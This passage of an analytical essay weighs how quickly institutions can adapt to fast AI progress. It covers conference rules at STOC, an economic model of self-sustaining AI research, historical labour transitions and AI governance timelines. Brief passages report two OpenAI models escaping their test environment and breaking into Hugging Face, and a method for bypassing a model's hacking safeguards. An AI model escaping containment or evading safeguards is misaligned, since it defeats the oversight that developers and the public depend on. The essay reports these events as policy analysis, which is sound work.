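Research in the discipline changed within months, but other parts of the profession, including the career ladder, hardly changed. Several survey respondents complained that nobody in authority had told them how hiring, funding or publication would change. One asked for guidance "instead of platitudes". Another feared that a university would choose $2,000 of AI use over a $40,000 postdoctoral grant.

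### How a conference responded

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, did act quickly. By November 2026 the public list of submissions for its 2027 edition had reached 1,665, compared with about 800 submissions for each of the previous two editions. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

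The committee adopted experimental rules for 2027:

- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject. Because of AI, it no longer is, so the committee now requires a video as direct evidence of understanding. One of the young mathematicians in the survey independently proposed that journals require the same.

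STOC could move quickly because one committee runs each edition, and the next can drop a rule that fails. Nobody had to pass a law, and an author who dislikes the rules can submit elsewhere. It is unclear whether the rules work, since submissions doubled despite the cap and reviewers still have to read them. A conference can also decide only for itself. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well candidates understand them, but each university has to decide whether to do so.

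Mathematics is now short of people who can digest proofs, rather than of proofs themselves. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning that results could arrive faster than anyone can review them.

### Which parts of society resemble mathematics?

Three advantages help explain the speed of mathematics. Its product is text, so an AI system can produce finished work without factories or patients. Checking can take little effort, because a computer can verify a proof written in a suitable formal language. Proving a theorem also requires no licence. Other activities share some of these traits.

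| Activity | Digital product | Cheap to check | Legal permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes, in a formal language | No |
| Writing software | Yes | Often, by running it | Seldom |
| Sending appeals, claims and complaints to government | Yes | No | No |
| Deciding those appeals and claims | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Testing a new medicine | No | No, it takes years | Yes |
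| Passing a law | Yes | No | Yes, a vote |

In markets, software is the closest match. Much of finance and advertising also deals in digital products and gets quick feedback, though finance faces more legal barriers. Public institutions match only in part. AI can help anyone write a planning objection or a tax appeal in minutes, but an official with legal authority has to decide it, and there is no automatic test of whether the decision was fair. A court or benefits office could therefore face the same surge in submissions as STOC without being free to limit everyone to five. Faster AI progress would then affect the office through the submissions it receives, long before it adopted any AI itself.

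It is therefore misleading to speak of a single transition time for a whole society. W could be a year or two for a software firm and decades for drug testing. A public office could face pressure to change within a year or two but take decades to reform.

### When AI progress feeds itself

The comparison so far has been between current AI and current institutions. Many people with short timelines expect AI to speed up its own development so much that today's lags will stop mattering. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what that would require.

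Cunningham and colleagues' model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power, A doubles. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. They call this the core feedback loop. Past discoveries also directly affect how easy it is to find new ones. They can help, but in most industries improvements get harder to find.

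They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of capability on new discoveries) × (effect of A on capability) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured in proportion to A. If a 1% rise in A also raises the flow of improvements by 1%, A keeps growing at the same rate. If the flow rises by less, growth slows down. If it rises by more, growth speeds up, even if the company adds no researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" only for this last case. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

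To estimate how close AI is to the threshold, they rearrange the condition into three factors that have to multiply to more than 1:

1. The return on research. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research effort, which includes staff and computing power, has also grown about threefold a year. That gives a return of about 1.
2. The response of capability to better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, this is about 6.5. A 1% improvement in algorithms is worth about 0.065 points.
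3. The extra research productivity from one more point of capability. Almost nobody has measured this, so they solve for it. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself only if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably further below the threshold. They also think the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining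 acceleration in the near future.

The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point. But one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. That change alone would more than double the return on research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher.

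After this calibration, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That estimate doesn't show whether the speed-up would continue if staff and computing power were held fixed.

Faster AI progress could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total only to about 50. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

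### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up the rest of society. Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. A model that gets better at optimising code can help build its successor even if neither model gets better at running a school.

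Better algorithms may improve both narrow and broad capabilities at first, but each further gain in algorithms could add less to broad capabilities while narrow ones keep improving quickly. An AI researcher can try an idea, run a test and see the result, so AI can learn from millions of attempts. Managing a hospital ward offers few such tests, and the data needed to improve at it may be scarce. In the model, broad capabilities accelerate only if the feedback is strong enough to offset the shrinking benefit from better algorithms.

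Mathematics, like software and games, is near the narrow end because its results are easy to check. Its progress is therefore a good warning of what rapid change looks like, but it doesn't reliably indicate how soon the same thing will happen to social work. Kapoor and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. This is consistent with AI proving theorems while nine in ten executives see no effect on their firms.

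The gap could close suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while in use. AI could then learn messy jobs much as people do, and the shortage of data would matter less. Faster progress in narrow areas alone would also be enough to create some dangers, such as attacks on the software that runs banks and power grids.

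Slow adoption can also slow AI progress. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for the computing power to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if that computing power remains essential, even minor obstacles to using AI will slow companies' revenue growth and delay their next models. Local opposition can limit computing power more directly. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

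At present, though, investors fund much of the spending on AI because they expect it to make money later. As long as they keep doing so, AI can continue to improve quickly even if the economy has barely changed.

### Measurements that would settle the question

AI companies hold most of the missing data on the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on spending to run AI researchers. A company could also measure the 9% directly by randomly assigning research teams a newer or older model and comparing their progress. It is also unclear how far extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Companies could estimate this roughly by asking research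 managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

Testing whether narrow progress is becoming broad requires tasks without easy answers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials of open-ended AI research regularly as models improve. If expert reviewers reject the papers from one year's trials but accept those from the next, the gap between narrow and broad progress is closing.

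None of this would show whether society changes faster when AI does, but statisticians could test that by repeating the Danish study for each new group of adopters. Firms that started using AI in 2023 took until late 2025 to fall 11% below their expected employment. If firms that started in 2025, with far better models, reach the same gap within a year, better AI shortens the transition. If they also take two or three years, the pace depends on how quickly organisations adapt, at least in firms of that size. Governments could similarly record when AI-written claims or appeals first overwhelmed each of their offices and when that office changed its rules in response.

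## Do faster transitions do more damage?

The argument from short timelines depends on the assumption that a change does more harm when it happens over fewer years. That isn't obvious, because if AI is going to destroy a certain number of jobs anyway, an early arrival might bring the harm forward without adding to it.

The classic case for the assumption is in *The Great Transformation* (1944), by the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Under the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs, English landowners enclosed common land and turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture. Wool was profitable and later supported the textile industry, but villages lost houses, jobs and local food. The Crown repeatedly passed laws against enclosure. Landowners got round them by packing juries with their own servants, or by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture so that it counted as ploughed. Later historians called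 the laws futile because enclosure went ahead.

Polanyi replied that slowing a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it. In his view, the pace decided whether people who had lost their land could find another living before the loss ruined them. This means comparing the speed of the change with the speed at which people adjust, as in the inequality L/s > P + W. He believed England escaped grave damage only because the Crown kept the pace bearable.

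His evidence for this is thin. He had no comparable country without the laws to set against England, and he accepted that the laws never seriously obstructed enclosure, which makes it hard to credit them with saving the country. Later economists have had better data, though mostly about other questions.

### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

Polanyi thought industrialisation did far more damage than enclosure had. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, gives figures that seem to support him:

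| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

For sixty years, workers received little of the gain from new technology. Friedrich Engels described their condition in 1845, just as wages were beginning to catch up.

Allen's explanation is that machines and growing cities needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%, and capitalists saved and invested part of them. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then grew along with output.

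To test this, Allen built a model in which landlords and capitalists save and workers don't. He fitted it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. He then changed one thing at a time. When productivity grew at its pre-industrial rate, inequality didn't rise, but the economy didn't grow either. When technology improved as it actually did but the population stayed constant, wages kept up with output. In this model, faster technical progress hurt workers only because the country also had to house and equip a rapidly growing population.

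Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that real earnings lagged far behind output per worker. Using newer estimates, he finds that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by about 12%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell to 44% by 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60%.

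Much of the disagreement about shares of national income comes from the choice of prices. Workers spent their wages largely on food, while their employers sold goods such as cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper. Wages therefore grew more slowly relative to the price of what workers bought than relative to the price of what they made. Crafts argues that shares should be calculated using the price of what workers made, and Allen did not have the data for this. The price of what workers bought is still the right one to use for living standards, which rose very little on either account.

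Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress cutting labour's share "must look elsewhere". If he is right, technology changed too slowly in this period to show that faster transitions do more harm. Living standards still stayed nearly flat for half a century.

### American regions after the China shock

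The surge in Chinese exports after 2000 was much quicker. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares 722 American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. It measures each zone's exposure as the average growth in imports from China across industries, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs. A town that made furniture was therefore much more exposed than one that made aircraft.

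Imports might also have risen because American demand changed, which could affect jobs directly. To address this, the three economists use Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict each zone's exposure. If imports of Chinese furniture surged in all of these countries at once, the cause was probably in China.

The shock stopped growing around 2010, but the damage was still there in 2019. Over the whole period, competition from China reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points. The overall employment rate fell by about 86% of that amount, so other jobs made up for little of the loss. Few people left the affected areas, except immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39.

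Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, use records that follow individual workers, and their picture is more complicated. These are their results for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, in percentage points relative to less exposed zones:

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as a share of the 2000 working-age population | −0.8 | −1.4 |
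| Other jobs, as a share of the 2000 working-age population | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the exposed places had more than replaced the jobs they lost, but a smaller share of their residents worked because population had grown faster than employment. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paying industries such as retail, restaurants and care, and many went to immigrants and to people who had been children in 2000. Contrary to what economists had expected, the people who had worked in the factories became less likely to take a job in another area. By 2019 they were nearly as likely to have a job as former factory workers from other places, but fewer of them held well-paid jobs.

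Neither study isolates the effect of speed. Every zone faced the shock over the same years, so the zones that lost the most jobs also lost them the fastest. The comparison can't show whether a town that lost 5,000 jobs in seven years would have done better losing them over thirty.

Two other episodes that Autor and colleagues discuss suggest that the damage depends on more than speed. Coal mining declined over decades, yet employment in coal regions was still depressed more than 25 years after the downturn began in 1980, although the effects were smaller than those of Chinese competition. Japanese exports surged between 1975 and 1985, but researchers found no effect on employment rates in the places that competed with them. Those places had higher incomes, more graduates and more patents. In the China shock too, the worst-hit regions had few graduates and a narrow range of industries. Local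 conditions such as education and the mix of industries may have mattered as much as the speed of the change.

All these estimates compare some regions with others, so they don't measure the effect on the whole country. The models that estimate the national effect show a small gain for the United States from trade with China, even though many regions probably became poorer.

### When compression adds to the harm

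Speed should matter when people lose jobs faster than they can retrain. As an invented example, suppose that automation destroys 100,000 jobs in a region whose colleges can retrain 5,000 people a year. If the losses are spread over 20 years, 5,000 people lose their jobs each year and the colleges can retrain all of them, so nobody waits long. If the losses are spread over four years, 25,000 people lose their jobs each year, but the colleges can still retrain only 5,000. After four years, 80,000 people are waiting, and the colleges need another 16 years to retrain them all.

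Now suppose training places are unlimited, but only a fifth of the people out of work find a new job each year. On average, people then wait five years for a new job, whether the old jobs disappear quickly or slowly.

| | Jobs go over 20 years | Jobs go over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places a year: average wait | Almost none | 8 years |
| 5,000 training places a year: most people waiting at once | Almost none | 80,000 |
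| A fifth find work each year: average wait | 5 years | 5 years |
| A fifth find work each year: most people waiting at once | About 25,000 | About 74,000 |

A faster transition makes people wait longer for work only if they get in one another's way, for example by competing for the same training places or vacancies. That is likely in a town where one industry dominates. Even if they don't get in one another's way, three times as many people are out of work at the peak as in a slower transition. A benefits office that copes with 25,000 claimants might not cope with 74,000, so an institution can be overwhelmed even if the average worker is no worse off.

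In the example, a slower transition can also reduce output. In the second case, the region produces more if the old jobs disappear quickly, because people reach their new jobs eight years earlier on average. In the first case, it gains very little from the faster change. The machines take over the old work sooner, but the workers they replace wait for a training place, and the main effect is to move income from those workers to the machines' owners. A technology that does something no worker could do is different. If AI finds a cure for a disease, slowing it down means more people die, however well everyone else has adjusted.

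### Three models of the pace of change

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), the economists Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar ask why some transitions take a long time. In their model, a new technology raises the pay of people with certain skills. Existing workers can move into the better-paid work if their skills carry over. Young people can choose what to learn before they start work, but this changes the workforce only as each generation enters it. If the new skills are very different from the old ones, few existing workers can move, so the pay gap becomes large and closes only as young people replace older workers.

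The three economists test this on recent technologies that favour cognitive skills. In rich countries, young workers moved into cognitive occupations in large numbers, while older workers mostly did not. *Places versus people* similarly finds that new entrants did much of the adjusting.

"Slow" in their title describes how the economy responds, and the slow transitions are more unequal at first. A sudden technology that people can easily learn to work with might therefore do less harm than a gradual one that requires a new education. But if adjustment does depend on new generations, a shorter transition is a serious problem. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across all ages, half of the workforce reaches retirement age during a 20-year transition, but only a tenth does during a four-year one. A student who starts a four-year degree at the beginning of the shorter transition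 also has to guess which skills employers will want at the end of it.

Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo look at what a government should do about this in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022). They assume that workers take time to move out of a declining occupation and can't fully insure themselves against the lost income. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the technology arrives gradually, many workers have already left by the time wages in the old occupation reach their lowest point, so fewer people suffer the full loss.
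2. A temporary tax on the technology slows its spread. A small tax costs the economy little, because firms postpone only the uses that were barely worth adopting.
3. The same tax protects the income of people who are doing badly, so at first the benefit is larger than the cost.
4. As workers move to other jobs, fewer people need protecting, and the government should phase the tax out.

Lehr and Restrepo apply their formulas to Chinese imports and to the automation of routine jobs. They allow for the possibility that protected workers will put less effort into moving, and for the help that income taxes and welfare programmes already give. The better those programmes are, the weaker the case for slowing the technology. Their work is the most direct support for Polanyi's view, but they argue for delaying a technology that will eventually make the country richer, not for stopping it.

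*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) models harm that people may be unable to undo. Firms in many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that is improving faster but might cause a disaster. The damage from a disaster would be proportional to the new technology's productivity, and some sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up as confidence grows. Unregulated firms adopt it too fast because they don't pay for all the damage they might do to others.

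Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A sector that waits a year loses that year's benefits, but one that adopts too early may be stuck with damage that grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

Waiting is more valuable when people cannot undo the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting a year costs $2 billion in lost benefits, and that there is a 10% chance the technology has a flaw that would do $50 billion of permanent damage unless the extra year revealed it. Waiting would save an expected $5 billion, more than it costs. If firms could repair the damage for $10 billion, waiting would save an expected $1 billion, so going ahead would be better.

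This is the most relevant of the three models to concerns about a permanent loss of control, but it assumes the disputed point that the technology might do irreversible harm. It shows how to act given that risk, but does not establish whether AI will do such harm to a democracy or a court system. It also leaves out rival countries, which might adopt the technology while a cautious country waits.

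### From lost jobs to failed institutions

The furniture workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition gave up a lot of income, sometimes for the rest of their careers, but they could still vote, and employers still wanted workers of some kind. The claim that structural failure is a first-order problem depends on a worse outcome, where an institution stops working and people can't restore it.

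A temporary shock can have this effect if it damages whatever would normally repair the harm. Suppose the region in the retraining example started with 200,000 workers, whose taxes pay for the colleges, and that the colleges close if fewer than two-thirds of the workers have jobs. In the 20-year transition, almost everyone stays in work and the colleges stay open. In the four-year transition, the same number of jobs disappear, but the number of people in work falls to 140,000 after three years and below two-thirds during the fourth. The colleges then close, and tens of thousands of people never retrain.

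The American evidence fits part of this pattern. Studies that Autor and colleagues review found that regions exposed to Chinese competition collected less tax and provided fewer public services. But the regions regained jobs after 2010, so the decline didn't reinforce itself indefinitely. National programmes also still worked, and most of the extra government money that reached these regions came through Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people. If AI cut employment across the country, the national government would lose revenue at the same time as the regions.

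Job losses can also lead to lasting failure through politics. Polanyi believed that people who suffered from unregulated markets sought protection through tariffs, trade unions and social legislation. Dale, in *Karl Polanyi's The Great Transformation*, interprets this "protective counter-movement" as community reasserting itself against market society. In Polanyi's account, protection and markets eventually blocked each other, and the breakdown of the gold standard in the early 1930s helped to bring down political systems. Research on the China shock has also linked exposure to Chinese import competition with political extremism. But the collapse Polanyi described came more than a century after industrialisation began, so it is much better evidence that economic dislocation can destroy institutions than that faster dislocation is more likely to.

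Societies have also recovered from many transitions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that they eventually developed new norms and institutions to govern printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons. It proposes watching whether labour markets, education and law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. This is a reasonable test of speed, but an overwhelmed institution might still recover.

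To show that faster transitions cause lasting failure as well as adjustment costs, one would need to compare governments that faced similar losses at different speeds, such as losing the same share of tax revenue over three years or over twenty. If the faster group more often lost fair elections or working courts, and didn't regain them once revenue recovered, that would be good evidence that speed itself does permanent damage. Neither the wage data nor the trade data contain such a comparison. Dangers such as a coup with an automated army would require different evidence, because the harm comes from who controls the machines and not from a backlog of people waiting to adjust.

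In the historical cases, British weavers and American factory workers, or at least their children, could find other work. But if AI does nearly all cognitive work and robots eventually do the rest, there may be no new jobs to retrain for. In the example, no one would retrain, and 100,000 people would end up out of work whether the transition took four years or twenty. A slower transition would still give them more years of wages and more time to use their leverage before they lost it.

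## How quickly can governments adapt?

Extra years protect people only if governments use them to adapt. The number of years governments need depends on how long they take to adapt (L) and how much they can speed that up (s). Recent attempts to govern AI provide real dates for estimating both.

### The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general EU-wide law on AI, in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The later dates in this table come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the postponements that the EU agreed to in 2026.

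| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for companies that make general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses apply, 16 months late | 6 years 7 months |
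| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply, a year late | 7 years 3 months |

The figure for L depends on which row counts as having adapted. Passing the law took 39 months. Legislators then gave companies and regulators more time to prepare. They could have allowed less if they were in a hurry, but even the time they gave was too short. High-risk uses include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, and companies need technical standards to know what the rules require of such systems. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for these standards in May 2023. They missed the August 2025 deadline, so the Commission proposed postponing the rules.

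The postponement took about eight months, whereas the same institutions had needed 39 for the original law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), Parliament endorsed it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

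That was faster, but the task was easier. The amendment was much narrower, had a fixed deadline, and mainly gave companies more time. It also banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that it widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Its speed doesn't show that the EU could build a new system of regulation in eight months.

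The technology also changed while legislators were working. The 2021 proposal covered uses such as facial recognition, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models later. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the breach fell into a grey area because the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. One of the Act's main negotiators in the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. If each new kind of danger requires another amendment, part of L starts again.

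Governments also need staff to use their legal powers. The EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Member states, which are responsible for much of the rest of the Act, were also late. They were supposed to set up contact points for market surveillance by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

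*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists on AI policy over two rounds in mid-2024, before any of these delays. The specialists agreed that whether regulation lasts depends more on how authorities carry it out and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. The panel was small and included few people from industry, but the next two years supported its conclusion, since better wording in the Act would not have added to the 36 people available to check the models.

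### Treaties and vetoes

States have spent 13 years at the United Nations in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human involvement. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to develop new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

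The proposed timetable for talks on an AI weapons treaty was slow despite broad support. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) notes that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject three weeks earlier. The committee chair proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, while a group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft treaty in 2027.

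Negotiating every working day would not have produced a binding treaty, because the talks operate by consensus and the countries with the most advanced weapons object. Even if delegates used AI to draft a text in an afternoon, Russia could still refuse it. For an institution like this, L is the time until a government changes its mind or the others go ahead without it, so working faster does not shorten L proportionally. Countries that went ahead could bind themselves, but not the main producers of the weapons.

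### Fast responses

Governments have also acted in days. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Republican senators published a first version of the main American relief bill on 19 March, the Senate passed it 96–0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it two days later. It committed about $2.2 trillion and was the third relief law that month.

Congress could move that fast partly because it was sending money through existing channels, such as the tax authority and the states' unemployment offices. Weaknesses in those channels also limited what the law could do. Many states ran unemployment benefits on computers that were too old to calculate a share of each worker's former pay and couldn't be modernised in time, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work.

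The American government acted even faster against two AI models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Fable 5 had been on the market for less than two weeks. The company says it could comply at once only by switching both models off for all customers.

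The letter did not detail the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the order also affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos 5. The government restored access for about 100 organisations after two weeks and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

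Congress responded to the same family of models at its usual pace. Parekh reports that in April, on the day Anthropic warned that Mythos was too dangerous to release, a Democratic and a Republican representative drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later, neither that bill nor dozens of other safety proposals had come to a vote, and the chairman of the House committee responsible did not expect one before 2027.

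| Decision | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | One government department | Hours from order to shutdown, 18 days to reversal |
| Main US pandemic relief law | Both houses of Congress and the president | 8 days from first text to signature |
| Postponement of AI Act rules | European Parliament and 27 governments | 8 months |
| The AI Act itself | European Parliament and 27 governments | 39 months |
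| US bill for safety tests | Both houses of Congress and the president | No vote in its first five months |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Every state in the talks | 13 years to agree to start drafting |

Executives usually act faster than legislatures because fewer people have to agree. Congress did pass pandemic relief quickly, because nearly every member wanted the same thing and nobody had to give anything up immediately to pay for it. A law on AI testing, by contrast, would impose costs on particular companies, and its opponents fear losing ground to China.

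### How haste moves power

If AI creates emergencies faster than legislatures can respond, the decisions fall to whoever can act alone. These may be officials who stretch their existing powers, so a slow parliament doesn't necessarily leave a danger unregulated.

The June order fits this description. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies its most likely basis as a 2018 law on exports with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send private letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China. Nobody had used it to cut off every foreigner from a product previously free of export controls. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military uses of its models, and some people suspected that the government had singled the company out. Because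 the government published neither the order nor its reasons, outsiders could not confirm or dismiss that suspicion.

Other companies adjusted to the order without a vote in Congress. Nextgov reports that OpenAI initially restricted three of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after talking to officials, though the company said such reviews should not become the long-term norm.

The government took only one evening to stop a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so it did not lack speed. Weyl and colleagues treat the order as a sign that AI has outrun the institutions meant to govern it. They are right that something was missing, but it was a public rule about when to stop a product, with evidence that others could check and a way to appeal. Some of a legislature's slowness comes from providing these safeguards, since hearings and debates give people who would lose from a decision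 the chance to object.

A fast executive is still useful. If Fable 5 had really given any user the means to shut down a power grid, a 39-month legislative process would have been too slow to help. Legislatures can prepare for such emergencies by passing a law that defines which dangers justify blocking a model, requires the government to publish its reasons, and ends the block after a fixed period unless a court or parliament renews it. Anthropic's statement asked for a similar power to block unsafe models, under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". Legislators have to write such a law before the emergency, so it uses up preparation time (P).

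For people who worry about structural failure, this complicates the call for governments to speed up. Emergency powers can make L/s small enough to meet a deadline, but they can also weaken the democratic control that the effort was meant to protect. The danger grows if emergencies become frequent, because a legislature that never has time to take part gradually loses its role without anyone abolishing it.

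### Disclosure first, binding rules later

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, Amodei still recommended starting with disclosure laws like California's SB 53. Legislators could use what companies disclosed to write binding rules later.

Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, objected that passing disclosure laws first and stricter ones later doesn't suit someone who expects powerful AI in one or two years. California passed SB 53, a light disclosure law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Hashim asked why legislators would then pass stricter laws in less than a year, as Amodei thought might be necessary.

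Counting from ChatGPT is a little harsh, since California took about a year to enact SB 53 after its governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. The veto also explains why a company might ask for disclosure first, since politicians would accept it. But even at one year per law, a two-year forecast leaves time only to pass a disclosure law and a binding law, not for a regulator to hire staff. The criticism is therefore sound if Amodei's forecast is right, though his original sequence is sensible if AGI is fifteen years away.

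By June, Amodei was asking for compulsory tests and a power to block releases, which answers much of the objection. Legislators could also combine the two steps in one law, with disclosure duties that begin at once and stricter duties that begin when a model passes a stated threshold. The AI Act has a similar threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that number without new legislation. But legislators have to choose a threshold before they have seen the danger, and the computing power used in training is a poor guide to whether a model will break out of a test.

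### Do visible shocks help?

Speed might also help institutions, because people respond more to sudden events than to slow ones, which they get used to. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests that serious international cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force political leaders to act. If so, a fast transition leaves less time but increases s, and may also persuade governments to start sooner.

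Suppose an institution needs ten years to adapt at its usual speed (the numbers here are invented). In a slow transition, it has twelve years before the harm becomes permanent, but nobody notices a problem for eight years, which leaves only four, and it does not adapt in time. In a fast transition, it has only five years, but a disaster at the end of the first year alarms everyone, and the institution then works at three times its usual speed. It finishes adapting about three years and four months later, eight months before the harm would become permanent.

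This result depends on the shock coming early and leaving the institution able to respond. A takeover by AI systems might give no warning of this kind. People also have to draw the right lesson from the shock. If a government responded to a flood of automated fraud by funding better spam filters when the real problem was that its courts couldn't handle the cases, it would have used up the public's attention for little benefit.

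The events of 2026 provide an early test. Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April and the Hugging Face breach in July were both highly visible, and by autumn politicians were paying much more attention to AI:

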